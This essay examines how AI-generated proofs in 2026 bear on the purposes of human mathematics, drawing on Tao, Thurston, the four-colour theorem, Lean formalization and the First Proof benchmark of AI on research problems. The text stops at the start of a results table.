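# Does human mathematics lose its purpose when AI proves the theorems?

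## What mathematicians do and what proofs are for

Research mathematicians ask questions about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects, and try to answer them with proofs, which are arguments that establish a statement beyond doubt from agreed starting points. Until the mid-2020s people found nearly all proofs, sometimes using a computer to work through the routine cases. In 2026 AI systems began to find them in large numbers, including proofs of statements that specialists had failed to prove for generations. On 20 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used models from the AI company Anthropic to produce a proof, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the spacing of the prime numbers. By then mathematicians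 had spent months arguing, in essays and lectures, about what remains for them to do and whether it is worth doing.

### From conjecture to theorem

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot yet prove. Once someone proves it, it becomes a theorem. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat asserted that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. (For n = 2 there are many, such as 3² + 4² = 5².) Computers later confirmed this for exponents into the millions, but checking individual exponents could not prove it for all of them, because there are infinitely many. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A referee found a gap in it, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor, and the proof was published in 1995.

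Referees are experts, usually unpaid, whom a journal asks to check a paper and judge whether it deserves publication. They do not always check every line. Papers in some fields run past a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that full checking happens mainly for the most prominent results. For other papers, referees rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", which is whether the argument has a clear strategy, shows where the difficulty lies and resembles methods that have worked before. This worked well enough while people wrote the proofs, because mathematicians with good intuition tend to make mistakes that someone can fix. Smell is a poor guide to AI-written mathematics, which can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake.

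Mathematics is unusual in how completely its practitioners can agree. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the standard rules of whole-number arithmetic, contradict one another. This was about as far from the mainstream as a claim can be, but when colleagues pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim. Rigour of this kind matters most to people who did not do the original work. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, suggests that researchers who use looser methods may know when to trust their own results, but others cannot tell, so a field needs strict proof more as it becomes more collaborative.

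Credit for a theorem goes to whoever proves it first, a convention mathematicians call priority. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia and founded a machine-learning company. He never wrote out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would, but later realized that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to do so.

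### Formal proof, Lean and Mathlib

A formal proof is written in a programming language, with every step explicit enough for a computer to check. The checking software is called a proof assistant, which course notes from Imperial College London describe as a program equipped with the axioms of mathematics. Asterisk's *Automating Math* traces such programs back to the 1980s; the Coq system has been in development since 1984. Mathematicians adopted them slowly because formalization, turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one, took so much work. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao still estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as much work as writing it.

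Most of the AI proofs of 2026 use a proof assistant called Lean. Its users usually build on a shared library called Mathlib rather than start from the axioms. Volunteers have defined the standard objects of mathematics in Mathlib and proved many theorems about them.

A very small theorem shows the difference between the two kinds of proof. If n is an even number, then m × n is even for every whole number m. In words, the proof goes as follows. Since n is even, it is some number k added to itself, so n = k + k. Then m × n = m × (k + k) = m × k + m × k. This is again a number added to itself, so it is even. In Lean the same theorem and proof look like this:

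```
import Mathlib

theorem even_of_even_factor (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The line beginning with "theorem" contains the statement. It introduces two natural numbers m and n, names the assumption that n is even h, and puts the conclusion after the last single colon. The four lines below it are tactics, which Lean's documentation describes as instructions for constructing a proof. The first tactic extracts the number k and the fact, labelled hk, that n = k + k. The next supplies m × k as the number whose double should equal m × n. Then "rw" replaces n with k + k, and "ring" does the remaining algebra. Lean expands the tactics into a complete chain of logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. If "Even" in the conclusion were changed to "Odd", no sequence of tactics would produce a proof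 that the kernel accepts.

By September 2026 AI systems wrote such code on request, so few people now need to write it by hand. Around the start of that month, Anthropic finished formalizing the whole proof of Fermat's last theorem.

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician had in mind. Klowden and Tao give a hypothetical example, again using Fermat's last theorem. Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, so an AI system that failed to exclude 0 could use 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to produce a valid formal proof that Fermat was wrong. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites David Loeffler and Michael Stoll for a milder case that did happen. Midway through a formalization project, they discovered that a statement Lean had accepted was not the theorem they meant. Lean gives functions arbitrary values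 where they are normally undefined (it sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0), and this convention had changed the meaning of the statement while leaving every proof valid. Somebody who knows the subject therefore still has to read the statement, though that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

People have also wanted more from proofs than correctness. In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a Lean file meets exactly, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that people can grasp, pass on and reuse. Proofs that met the first notion used to meet the second too, because nobody could assemble an enormous correct argument without first seeing why the theorem was true.

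They had begun to separate on a small scale well before 2026. A group is one of the basic structures of algebra, a set with a multiplication that can always be undone, and students learn its definition as a few short rules. In the 1990s William McCune used a theorem-proving program called OTTER to show that a single rule is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The mechanical proof takes about thirty lines, and a trained algebraist struggles to see how one line leads to the next. Akshay Venkatesh discusses this example in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* and says he could never use this definition in a course.

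De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an answer with a certificate is not yet a solution. This stretches the usual meaning of "solution", since a Lean proof does settle whether the statement is true. But even without that redefinition, they are right that people can now be certain that a theorem is true and have no idea why.

### Five meanings of "purpose"

Whether mathematics keeps its purpose depends on what "purpose" means. People who use the word may be making any of five claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

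The simplest reason for humans to do mathematics is that theorems would go unproved without them. Each open problem that an AI system solves weakens this reason, though less so if the system had a lot of help. People who think correct theorems are the whole aim of mathematics have few other reasons to offer, because on their view the ideal prover is an automated system that guarantees correctness. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* points out this implication while questioning the view.

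Others say that mathematics exists to produce human understanding, a view they usually credit to the geometer William Thurston. On this view, a proof that no one can follow is unfinished, and an AI system that generated thousands of them would leave the main task undone. The relevant evidence is whether people learn from AI proofs, how long it takes them, and whether an AI system could explain the proofs.

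Proving a theorem, like playing a game, may also have value as an achievement for the person who does it, regardless of how the result is used. De Toffoli and Duede take from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the idea that the process of playing matters as well as winning, so someone can play a fine game of Go and lose. They think mathematicians who fall back on this defence give up too much, since mathematics has aims that a game lacks. Still, it is the only one of the five defences that does not depend to some degree on what machines can do.

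Proofs also earn mathematicians recognition from their peers, in the form of standing, prizes and posts. Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten rules, as he knew them, definitions earn nothing, expository writing counts against its author, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems. He traces the attitude to G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge number theorist, who wrote that exposition "is work for second-rate minds". Bessis's own reputation rests on his proof of a well-known conjecture in his field, although he thinks the two definitions that made the proof possible were the better work. He still sees some merit in the system, because a hard theorem was difficult to fake and gave committees a fairly honest way to judge people. A theorem that may have come from a machine is much weaker evidence about its named author.

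The last claim is that mathematics sustains a community that teaches and reads. Advanced concepts survive only in people who have spent years learning them, and Venkatesh warns that nobody can take for granted the training system that makes this possible. Collas borrows the economic term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to use knowledge that others have produced. On the account he adopts, people acquire this ability only by doing research themselves. If so, free access to every AI proof could be of little use to a university that has stopped training people able to read them.

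### Why the goals of mathematics used to advance together

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has given the fullest account of how these purposes relate. His essay in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao 2026) grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI tools will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks at reasonable cost. If so, he says, mathematicians must decide what they want, which they have so far been able to leave vague.

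His own list, which he calls partial, has seven goals: solving open problems; developing theories and techniques; understanding the world; sustaining a community of mathematicians; training the next generation and letting it steer the subject; adding to a shared and cumulative body of knowledge; and making works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these usually brought progress on the rest. Someone working on a hard problem would invent a technique. Other researchers formed a community around it, students learned it, textbooks followed, and the theory often had applications elsewhere. A hiring committee could therefore count solved problems and trust that progress on the other goals would follow.

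Tao supports this with a typical story and no measurements, and Bessis's unwritten theorem shows that the link was never perfect. But there was good reason to expect it to hold, because people could rarely solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was a sign of one. The link depended on how people find proofs, and an AI system may find them differently.

Tao applies Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy. The usual wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Solved problems were a measure of the health of mathematics, and AI companies have made them a target. Tao gives two reasons to expect trouble. First, generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing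 measured. Second, the industry has a financial interest in achievements that are easy to quote, and these are largely the same achievements that mathematicians had been using as proxies for everything else.

Lean weakens the technical reason, because a proof that has passed its kernel does more than look correct. But Lean cannot ensure that anybody learns from a correct proof, and most of Tao's essay is about that problem.

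### Five stages in the life of a proof

To show what the count of solved problems leaves out, Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly corrects it. Under that goal, only generating proofs matters. Mathematicians have long known that this isn't enough, because strangers regularly email them false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So the goal must also include verifying proofs, which Lean and AI have made much faster.

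A proof may be verified without anyone understanding it. By August 2026 the Erdős problems database, a website of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some submitters said they were not qualified to judge. Tao's third stage is therefore exposition, writing or speaking that makes a proof understandable to others. He finds AI prose weak here because it explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

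Tao expects it to improve, but he sees a different danger in that. A human author's struggles leave traces in the text, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show the reader where to slow down. A perfectly smooth text would lack these traces. As evidence, Tao cites a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. He struggled through it when he was young, filling the margins with frustrated notes, and learned from it how Bourgain thought. This is one anecdote about an exceptionally able reader, and a clearer paper might have taught more people.

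Publication, by which Tao means acceptance by the community, comes next. Editors and referees do this work voluntarily and get little credit. He accepts that software could screen out submissions with missing references or incoherent writing, but does not believe it can replace human referees. One reason, according to Collas, is that referees also work out where a result belongs and what others can build on it, which a proof assistant's kernel does not do.

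The final stage, canonicalization, is the slowest. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the best one, connect it to neighbouring results and put it in the textbooks. Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process and the part least open to AI, because it needs broad agreement. He adds that today's AI tools learned from the textbooks and theories produced by earlier canonicalization. By his argument, a machine could draft an excellent textbook, but the draft would not canonicalize a result until mathematicians had debated and adopted it. Collas agrees that AI will not speed up the deliberation, though he thinks it can help each participant become able to take part.

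Tao uses the word "digestion" for what a community does with a proof after someone has found it. If AI speeds up the generation of proofs but not the later stages, unread proofs pile up, a condition he calls "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and the rule of priority all date from a time when proofs were scarce.

### Nobody needed, or nothing lost

Aaronson (2026), of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Any theorem he did prove would be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification. He wrote this on 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that human mathematicians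 are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems.

Taken literally, this gives up only the claim that people are needed for results. Enjoyment and edification remain, and they cover a good deal of what others mean by achievement and understanding. Three weeks later Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, went further in that direction. He wrote that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the latest AI papers, they would do new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as one more reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless one is happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. That exception is serious for anyone who values understanding because it leads to further results, since AI may come to do that part too.

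Collas, who works at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Kyoto, argues that the product of mathematics has always been human understanding, and he calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the residue of the work. Each person has to rebuild that understanding by passing from confusion to clarity, which he calls the journey. He thinks a machine can prove a theorem first but cannot make the journey for anyone, and that nothing it proves makes existing mathematics less worth learning. In his view, AI has exposed the old mistake of funding mathematics as though its purpose were to produce theorems.

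Part of this is true by definition. Collas states at the outset that "understanding" in his essay means human understanding, so machines do not produce it. His argument is more open to challenge on a factual point. In August 2026 he wrote that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, which he regards as the constructive half of mathematics, but that he would not bet against one learning to. If one did, he argues, people would still have to recognize a good choice as good. He also doesn't think the journey is safe, because institutions have never paid for it directly and could stop supporting it.

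Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, reaches a similar conclusion from Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". A right angle is such an object, since a listener may forget what it is but is unlikely to remember it slightly wrong. If mathematics consists of ideas that one mind can reproduce faithfully in another, then communication is part of mathematics, and a proof that stays inside a computer is at best raw material for it.

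Venkatesh draws less comfort from this than Collas does. Mathematicians invent concepts partly to save effort, because a good concept condenses a long argument into something a person can hold in mind. Machines also save effort, which weakens this reason for inventing concepts. Venkatesh gives an example from his own work, a paper whose appendix sets up an elaborate conceptual apparatus to decide whether a single number is positive or negative. He likes the apparatus, but writes that he and his co-author would not have gone to the trouble of building it if a machine could have found the sign.

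## Two cases before AI: the four-colour theorem and Thurston's foliations

Mathematicians had proofs they did not understand long before 2026. In 1976 a computer helped settle the four-colour problem, and many people who believed the answer were unhappy with the proof. In the same decade William Thurston, without relying on a machine, proved theorems about foliations so fast that other mathematicians left the subject. Nobody has overturned the results in either case, so errors do not explain the unhappiness or the departures.

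### A theorem about colouring maps

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

The eventual proof follows a plan that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Each country becomes a dot, called a vertex, and a line joins two vertices when their countries share a border. This gives a planar graph, one whose lines do not cross. If any planar graph needed five colours, there would be a smallest one that did. Removing a vertex from it would leave a graph that can be coloured with four. If the vertex can always be put back and given one of those four colours, then no planar graph needs five.

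Kempe therefore needed a vertex with few neighbours, and a formula of Leonhard Euler's guarantees one. Extra lines only make colouring harder, so assume that the lines divide the plane entirely into triangles. A graph of this kind with V vertices has 3V − 6 lines. Write d(v) for the number of neighbours of a vertex v. Each line has two ends, so adding up over all vertices gives

Σ (6 − d(v)) = 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12.

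The total is positive, so at least one vertex has five neighbours or fewer. If it has three, a colour is free. Suppose it has four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe follows the chain of red and blue vertices that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, he swaps red and blue along it, and red becomes free. If it does, the chain cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so he can swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side only, which frees green.

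Kempe's argument for a vertex with five neighbours used two colour swaps, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Mathematicians took another 86 years to resolve that case.

The repair replaces the single awkward vertex with a long list of larger patterns, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, usually because any colouring of the ring of vertices around it extends to the inside after swaps like Kempe's. A list is unavoidable if every map contains at least one configuration on it. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, there can be no smallest counterexample, so the theorem is true.

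Heinrich Heesch found a way to show that a list is unavoidable. He treated 6 − d(v) as an electric charge on each vertex v and wrote rules for moving charge between vertices without changing the total, which is 12. If a map contained nothing on the list, the rules would leave no vertex with positive charge, which is impossible when the total is positive. In 1970 one of his experiments led to about 8,900 configurations, some with rings of 18 vertices. The number of essentially different colourings to test rises from 31 for a ring of six to nearly 200,000 for a ring of 14.

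Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, improved the rules until no ring had more than 14 vertices. According to *Wolfgang Haken, 1928–2022*, by Callahan, Kapovich and colleagues, the final argument had 487 rules. People worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and computers tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using about 1,200 hours of machine time. The July 1976 preprint listed 1,936 configurations, which the published version cut to 1,482 by removing redundant ones. According to the mathematician Robin Wilson's history of the project, Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would have needed about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

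### Why the proof disappointed people

When Haken lectured on the proof in Toronto, the audience filled the hall but gave only polite applause. One mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet its graduate students, on the grounds that they had brought improper methods into the subject. Critics asked whether the computer could have made an error that nobody noticed, whether an argument too long for anyone to work through by hand counts as a proof, and how much such an argument could explain (Jackson 2003).

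The first worry was reasonable, but the parts done by hand also contained many errors. Laurel Appel, one of the children who helped the two men, spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. The other fifty took five days to repair. A bad configuration was easy to replace with others, so no single error could invalidate the proof.

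In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston thought the controversy came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt. He was probably half right, because some people did doubt the proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) quotes the mathematician Ellen Gethner recalling arguments about whether a surge of electricity could have made the machine miss a configuration. When a simpler computer proof appeared in 1997, mathematicians accepted it at once, although it was no more of an explanation. Computers were familiar by then, which suggests that distrust of the machine had been a large part of the problem. Yet some specialists are still looking for a better reason why four colours suffice, which a more reliable proof would not by itself provide.

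The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took up the complaint that no human could carry out the proof. In a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, he argued that a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey, that is, go through and see that each step holds. Nobody has surveyed the four-colour proof. At a crucial point it relies on a report that a computer ran a program and got a certain output, which is like the report of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who says the theorem has been proved has changed what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the ensuing debate took up Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

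Tymoczko had found a real difference between the four-colour proof and earlier ones, even though mathematicians had always relied on arguments they had not surveyed. Thurston writes that as a graduate student he learned he could cite well-known theorems without having read their proofs. But when he doubted one, he could ask, and somebody would explain it or send him to a person or paper that could. Someone who doubted the reducibility of Appel and Haken's configurations could only run the program again. Whether to call this a new concept of proof or a new way of checking an old kind seems to me a smaller question than Tymoczko made it.

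### What later proofs cured

The 1997 proof, by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, needed 633 configurations and only 32 rules. A home computer could check it in a few hours. They used a computer for both halves of the argument because they trusted it more than hand calculation. In *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2014), they state that they gave no proofs of two lemmas and had a computer verify them instead.

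John Steinberger simplified the proof in a different way. Some of the earlier configurations were reducible only after a person or program had suitably modified them. His *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses none of these, so each configuration is simpler to test, but the list is longer, at 2,822, and takes more computer time to check.

In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, based on the approach of Robertson's group, in which a proof assistant checked both the human reasoning and the computation. A sceptic no longer has to trust programs written specially for this theorem, only the proof assistant's kernel. Thurston had predicted in 1994 that such tools would become part of mathematicians' ordinary working environment, but insisted that proofs people can understand would matter more. Gonthier's work supports both views, since it removed nearly all reason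 to doubt the theorem but did not give a short explanation of why it is true.

In March 2026, after nearly ten years of work, a team of six posted another proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). They use more than 8,200 configurations and write that no human needs to look at them. Their programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups coarse enough to process. This is the least surveyable proof so far. It has no formal version, partly because the computation needs a fast programming language that proof assistants do not yet fully cover.

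Yet the longer proof taught people more about planar graphs than the shorter ones had. The shorter proofs guarantee one reducible configuration in the graph. To colour a graph with n vertices, a program finds that configuration, removes a few vertices and starts again, which takes about n rounds of about n steps each, or n² steps. Inoue and colleagues prove that the number of reducible configurations that do not touch one another always grows in proportion to n. A program can deal with these together, so each round shrinks the graph by a fixed fraction. The rounds quickly get shorter, and the total is about n log n steps. For a million vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly twenty million steps instead of a trillion.

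The extra configurations are in "flat" regions, where every vertex has six neighbours, which earlier proofs did not use. Such regions also exist in graphs drawn on a doughnut and other surfaces, so the team hopes to prove colouring theorems there too. A proof can therefore include a long machine computation and still have a main idea that people can read and use. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

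### How Thurston emptied a field

A foliation divides a space into layers, called leaves, that fit together near every point like the pages of a closed book. Horizontal lines foliate the plane. On the surface of a doughnut, the leaves can be circles, or lines that wind round at a constant slope. For some slopes, a line never closes up but passes arbitrarily near every point of the surface, so leaves that look simple near each point can be very complicated as a whole. The surface of a ball has no foliation by curves, because curves drawn to cover it always fail to fit together at some point.

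One basic question is which spaces have foliations. Thurston began working on the subject as a graduate student, and he soon found a necessary and sufficient condition and proved several other major theorems. He could prove things faster than he could write them up. The American Mathematical Society gave him its Veblen Prize for this work in 1976, as *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records.

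By Thurston's own account, mathematicians began leaving foliations within a couple of years. They told him they were advising others, or being advised, not to go into the subject because he was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped entering it, and eventually he moved on too.

Thurston did not believe that people left foliations because the good questions had run out. The few who stayed did interesting work, and he thought neighbouring subjects would have advanced faster if more people had stayed. He gave two other reasons for the departures.

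His papers were hard to get into. They met the usual standards, but they recorded conclusions he had reached after long reflection and assumed a background that few readers shared. They also included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which meant a great deal to him and little to almost anyone else. The other reason was that his results left other people less to prove. Thurston had assumed that people wanted answers, which they could use to answer further questions. They also wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed theorems of their own to get jobs. David Bessis did something similar on a smaller scale when he announced a theorem that he never wrote up, which left nobody else a reason to prove it.

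This is Thurston's own memory of events some twenty years earlier, and he had something to defend, because he was replying to an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his later work as an example of insight published without a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object more generally to drawing conclusions about mathematics from the sayings of famous mathematicians, whose opinions on proof differ widely. Fashion may also explain why some mathematicians left the field, since Thurston himself writes that mathematicians follow fads because they do not like to work alone. I still find his account believable, mainly because it does him no credit, when he could have flattered himself by saying that he had solved everything.

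### Three-dimensional manifolds, done differently

Thurston had a chance to behave differently in his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds. These are spaces that look like ordinary space near each point but may close up on themselves, much as the Earth's surface looks flat from close by but closes up into a sphere. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. He soon proved this "geometrization conjecture" for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds, named after Wolfgang Haken of the four-colour proof.

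Few topologists at the time knew the hyperbolic geometry that the proof used, so Thurston put most of his effort into teaching them. He wrote notes for a graduate course and mailed instalments to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers formed seminars around the notes and wrote back that the notes were inspiring but that a single passage had taken three weeks to work out. Thurston concluded from a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980 that a proof depends on its audience. He could explain some parts of the proof to topologists there in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and with other parts it was the other way round.

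He was also slow to publish everything he could prove. This let others find and take credit for their own proofs, some of which introduced useful new concepts. By 1994 the field was thriving, and Thurston believed that people had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. He expected that a proof of the full conjecture would not simply extend his own, and Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s by a very different method.

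The comparison with foliations is only suggestive, because geometrization left a great open problem, with the Poincaré conjecture as a special case, that might have drawn people in whatever Thurston did. One drawback of his approach was that mathematicians relied for a while on a theorem whose proof was only partly in print. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn grant that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but say he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and a reliable written record. Their complaint was fair in 1994, but a Lean proof now addresses much of it, since a result can have a complete formal record while people are still learning the ideas.

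Thurston illustrated what he meant by understanding with seven ways to think of the derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, and the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. All seven describe the same object. A student who knows only the formal definition can check a proof and still lack most of what a mathematician uses to find one. Mathematicians pass on these ways of thinking largely by talking to each other, and Thurston thought the profession should give them credit for that work. He wrote that theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them", even if one person could prove them all.

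### An oracle that decides everything

In his essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagines a machine called PYTHIAGORA that immediately answers "true" or "false" to any statement a mathematician types in. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no actual computer could do this for every statement, but Rav sets that aside. If people prove theorems only to find out what is true, they could stop once they had such a machine and spend their time thinking of conjectures to type in.

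Rav thinks they would lose most of mathematics. A proof also contains methods, constructions and links to other problems, and these are often worth more than the theorem. Enayat (2026) supports him in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, noting that mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. The four-colour theorem is an even better example, because Kempe's proof was wrong but every correct proof since has used his colour swaps. If PYTHIAGORA had told Guthrie in 1852 that the conjecture was true, he would have had the right answer 124 years early, but he would not have learned from it how to colour a map.

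Lehalle (2026) writes in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that Rav's oracle, PYTHIAGORA, has now taken shape in AI systems joined to proof checkers. These systems go further than the oracle because they also produce proofs. This seems to be a serious problem for Rav, whose argument depends on what proofs contain.

Rav's own machine, PYTHIAGORA, could already have supplied proofs if a patient user asked the right questions. The user would first ask whether a statement has a formal proof of less than a million characters. If it does, the user would ask whether the first such proof in alphabetical order begins with "a", and continue one character at a time. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so the user would end up with the whole proof. If Rav's argument needed the proofs to be out of reach, it would therefore fail even for PYTHIAGORA.

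His main claim still holds. If proofs carry methods, a machine that prints proofs is more valuable than one that only gives verdicts. But it no longer follows that people must keep finding proofs themselves to get the methods. They could read the machine's proofs instead, provided they can recover the ideas from them. Enayat thinks they sometimes will, and that people may then reuse and teach what they find, but he expects most machine proofs to be esoteric and understanding to fall far behind. Lehalle objects that Lean proofs mix the main line of reasoning with its supporting details, so that a reader cannot tell which is which, though he allows that software may one day separate them. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, raises the same doubt about the Riemann hypothesis, asking whether anyone will ever understand the proof.

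Foliations are a harder test for Rav than either the four-colour theorem or his imaginary machine. Thurston's papers did contain good methods. A specialist willing to put in the time could have learned them, but most people chose to work on something else. So a proof can contain a method that readers don't learn, because they lack the background or see no benefit in learning it. OpenAI's release of 372 results in 2026 put many mathematicians in a similar position at once.

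AI may well lower the first of these barriers. A system that patiently answered questions at the asker's level would be a better guide to a new proof than Thurston's early papers, and it could give topologists and analysts separate explanations. Credit is a harder problem. Thurston could leave theorems for other people to prove because for a time only he knew how to prove them. If anyone can ask a machine for a proof, nobody can leave theorems for others in this way, and young mathematicians hoping to make a name in the subject will need to earn credit for something other than proving a theorem first.

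## First Proof: testing AI on unpublished research problems

Young mathematicians will need another way to earn credit only if AI can reliably prove the kind of theorem they used to build careers on. Company announcements are weak evidence of that. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarize the reasons Tao gave in his July lecture: companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, and don't make clear how much mathematicians helped. Part of a solution may also have already been in the literature. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project that tries to test AI in a way that avoids these problems.

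### Ten questions with encrypted answers

On 5 February the group published ten questions, each from a member's own research. The member had already proved the answer in about five pages or less but had not published the proof. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, and until then anyone could try the questions. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones. *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) compares them to problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student.

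Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted the answers in *First Proof* to be unpublished because AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that it was hard to tell whether they had solved a problem or found its solution. Two questions were compromised anyway. Martin Hairer had once posted a sketch of the proof for the first on his website, and a proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth already existed.

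The group tried the best public models of the time, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got correct proofs of only the ninth and tenth problems. Outsiders who had several models check one another added one more. The companies did better with in-house systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs by an unreleased model as probably correct and withdraws a sixth. Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. According to Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026), the two companies together solved perhaps eight of the ten.

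These figures are not comparable. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. Google said that nobody had intervened in its run, but no outsider had checked this claim.

The people who set the questions described the errors in their own trials. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works in every case, but some answers chose a different function for each case, which is much easier and already known. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process with a certain long-run behaviour and had ruled out building that behaviour into the rules, but the models used a standard recipe that does so. One answer to Andrew Blumberg's question cited a paper that did not exist. Shmuel Weinberger found a false lemma implying that a certain kind of map must leave some point fixed.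 Sliding the entire number line one step to the right is a map of that kind, and it moves every point.

Errors like these are hard to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a well-hidden fatal error in one of Google's two proofs for Weinberger's question. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Howlett that the models make mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. Yet the best answer to Tamara Kolda's question, about speeding up a computation, gave a faster method than her own. She then found its main idea in an older paper that the answer had not cited, and planned to use the idea herself, with credit.

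### Four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten more problems for *First Proof Second Batch*, with human proofs of up to eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, without human help, and could use only publicly available models. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the results.

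Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and at least two experts graded each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without a second check. Referees could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

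| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost per problem | Total cost |
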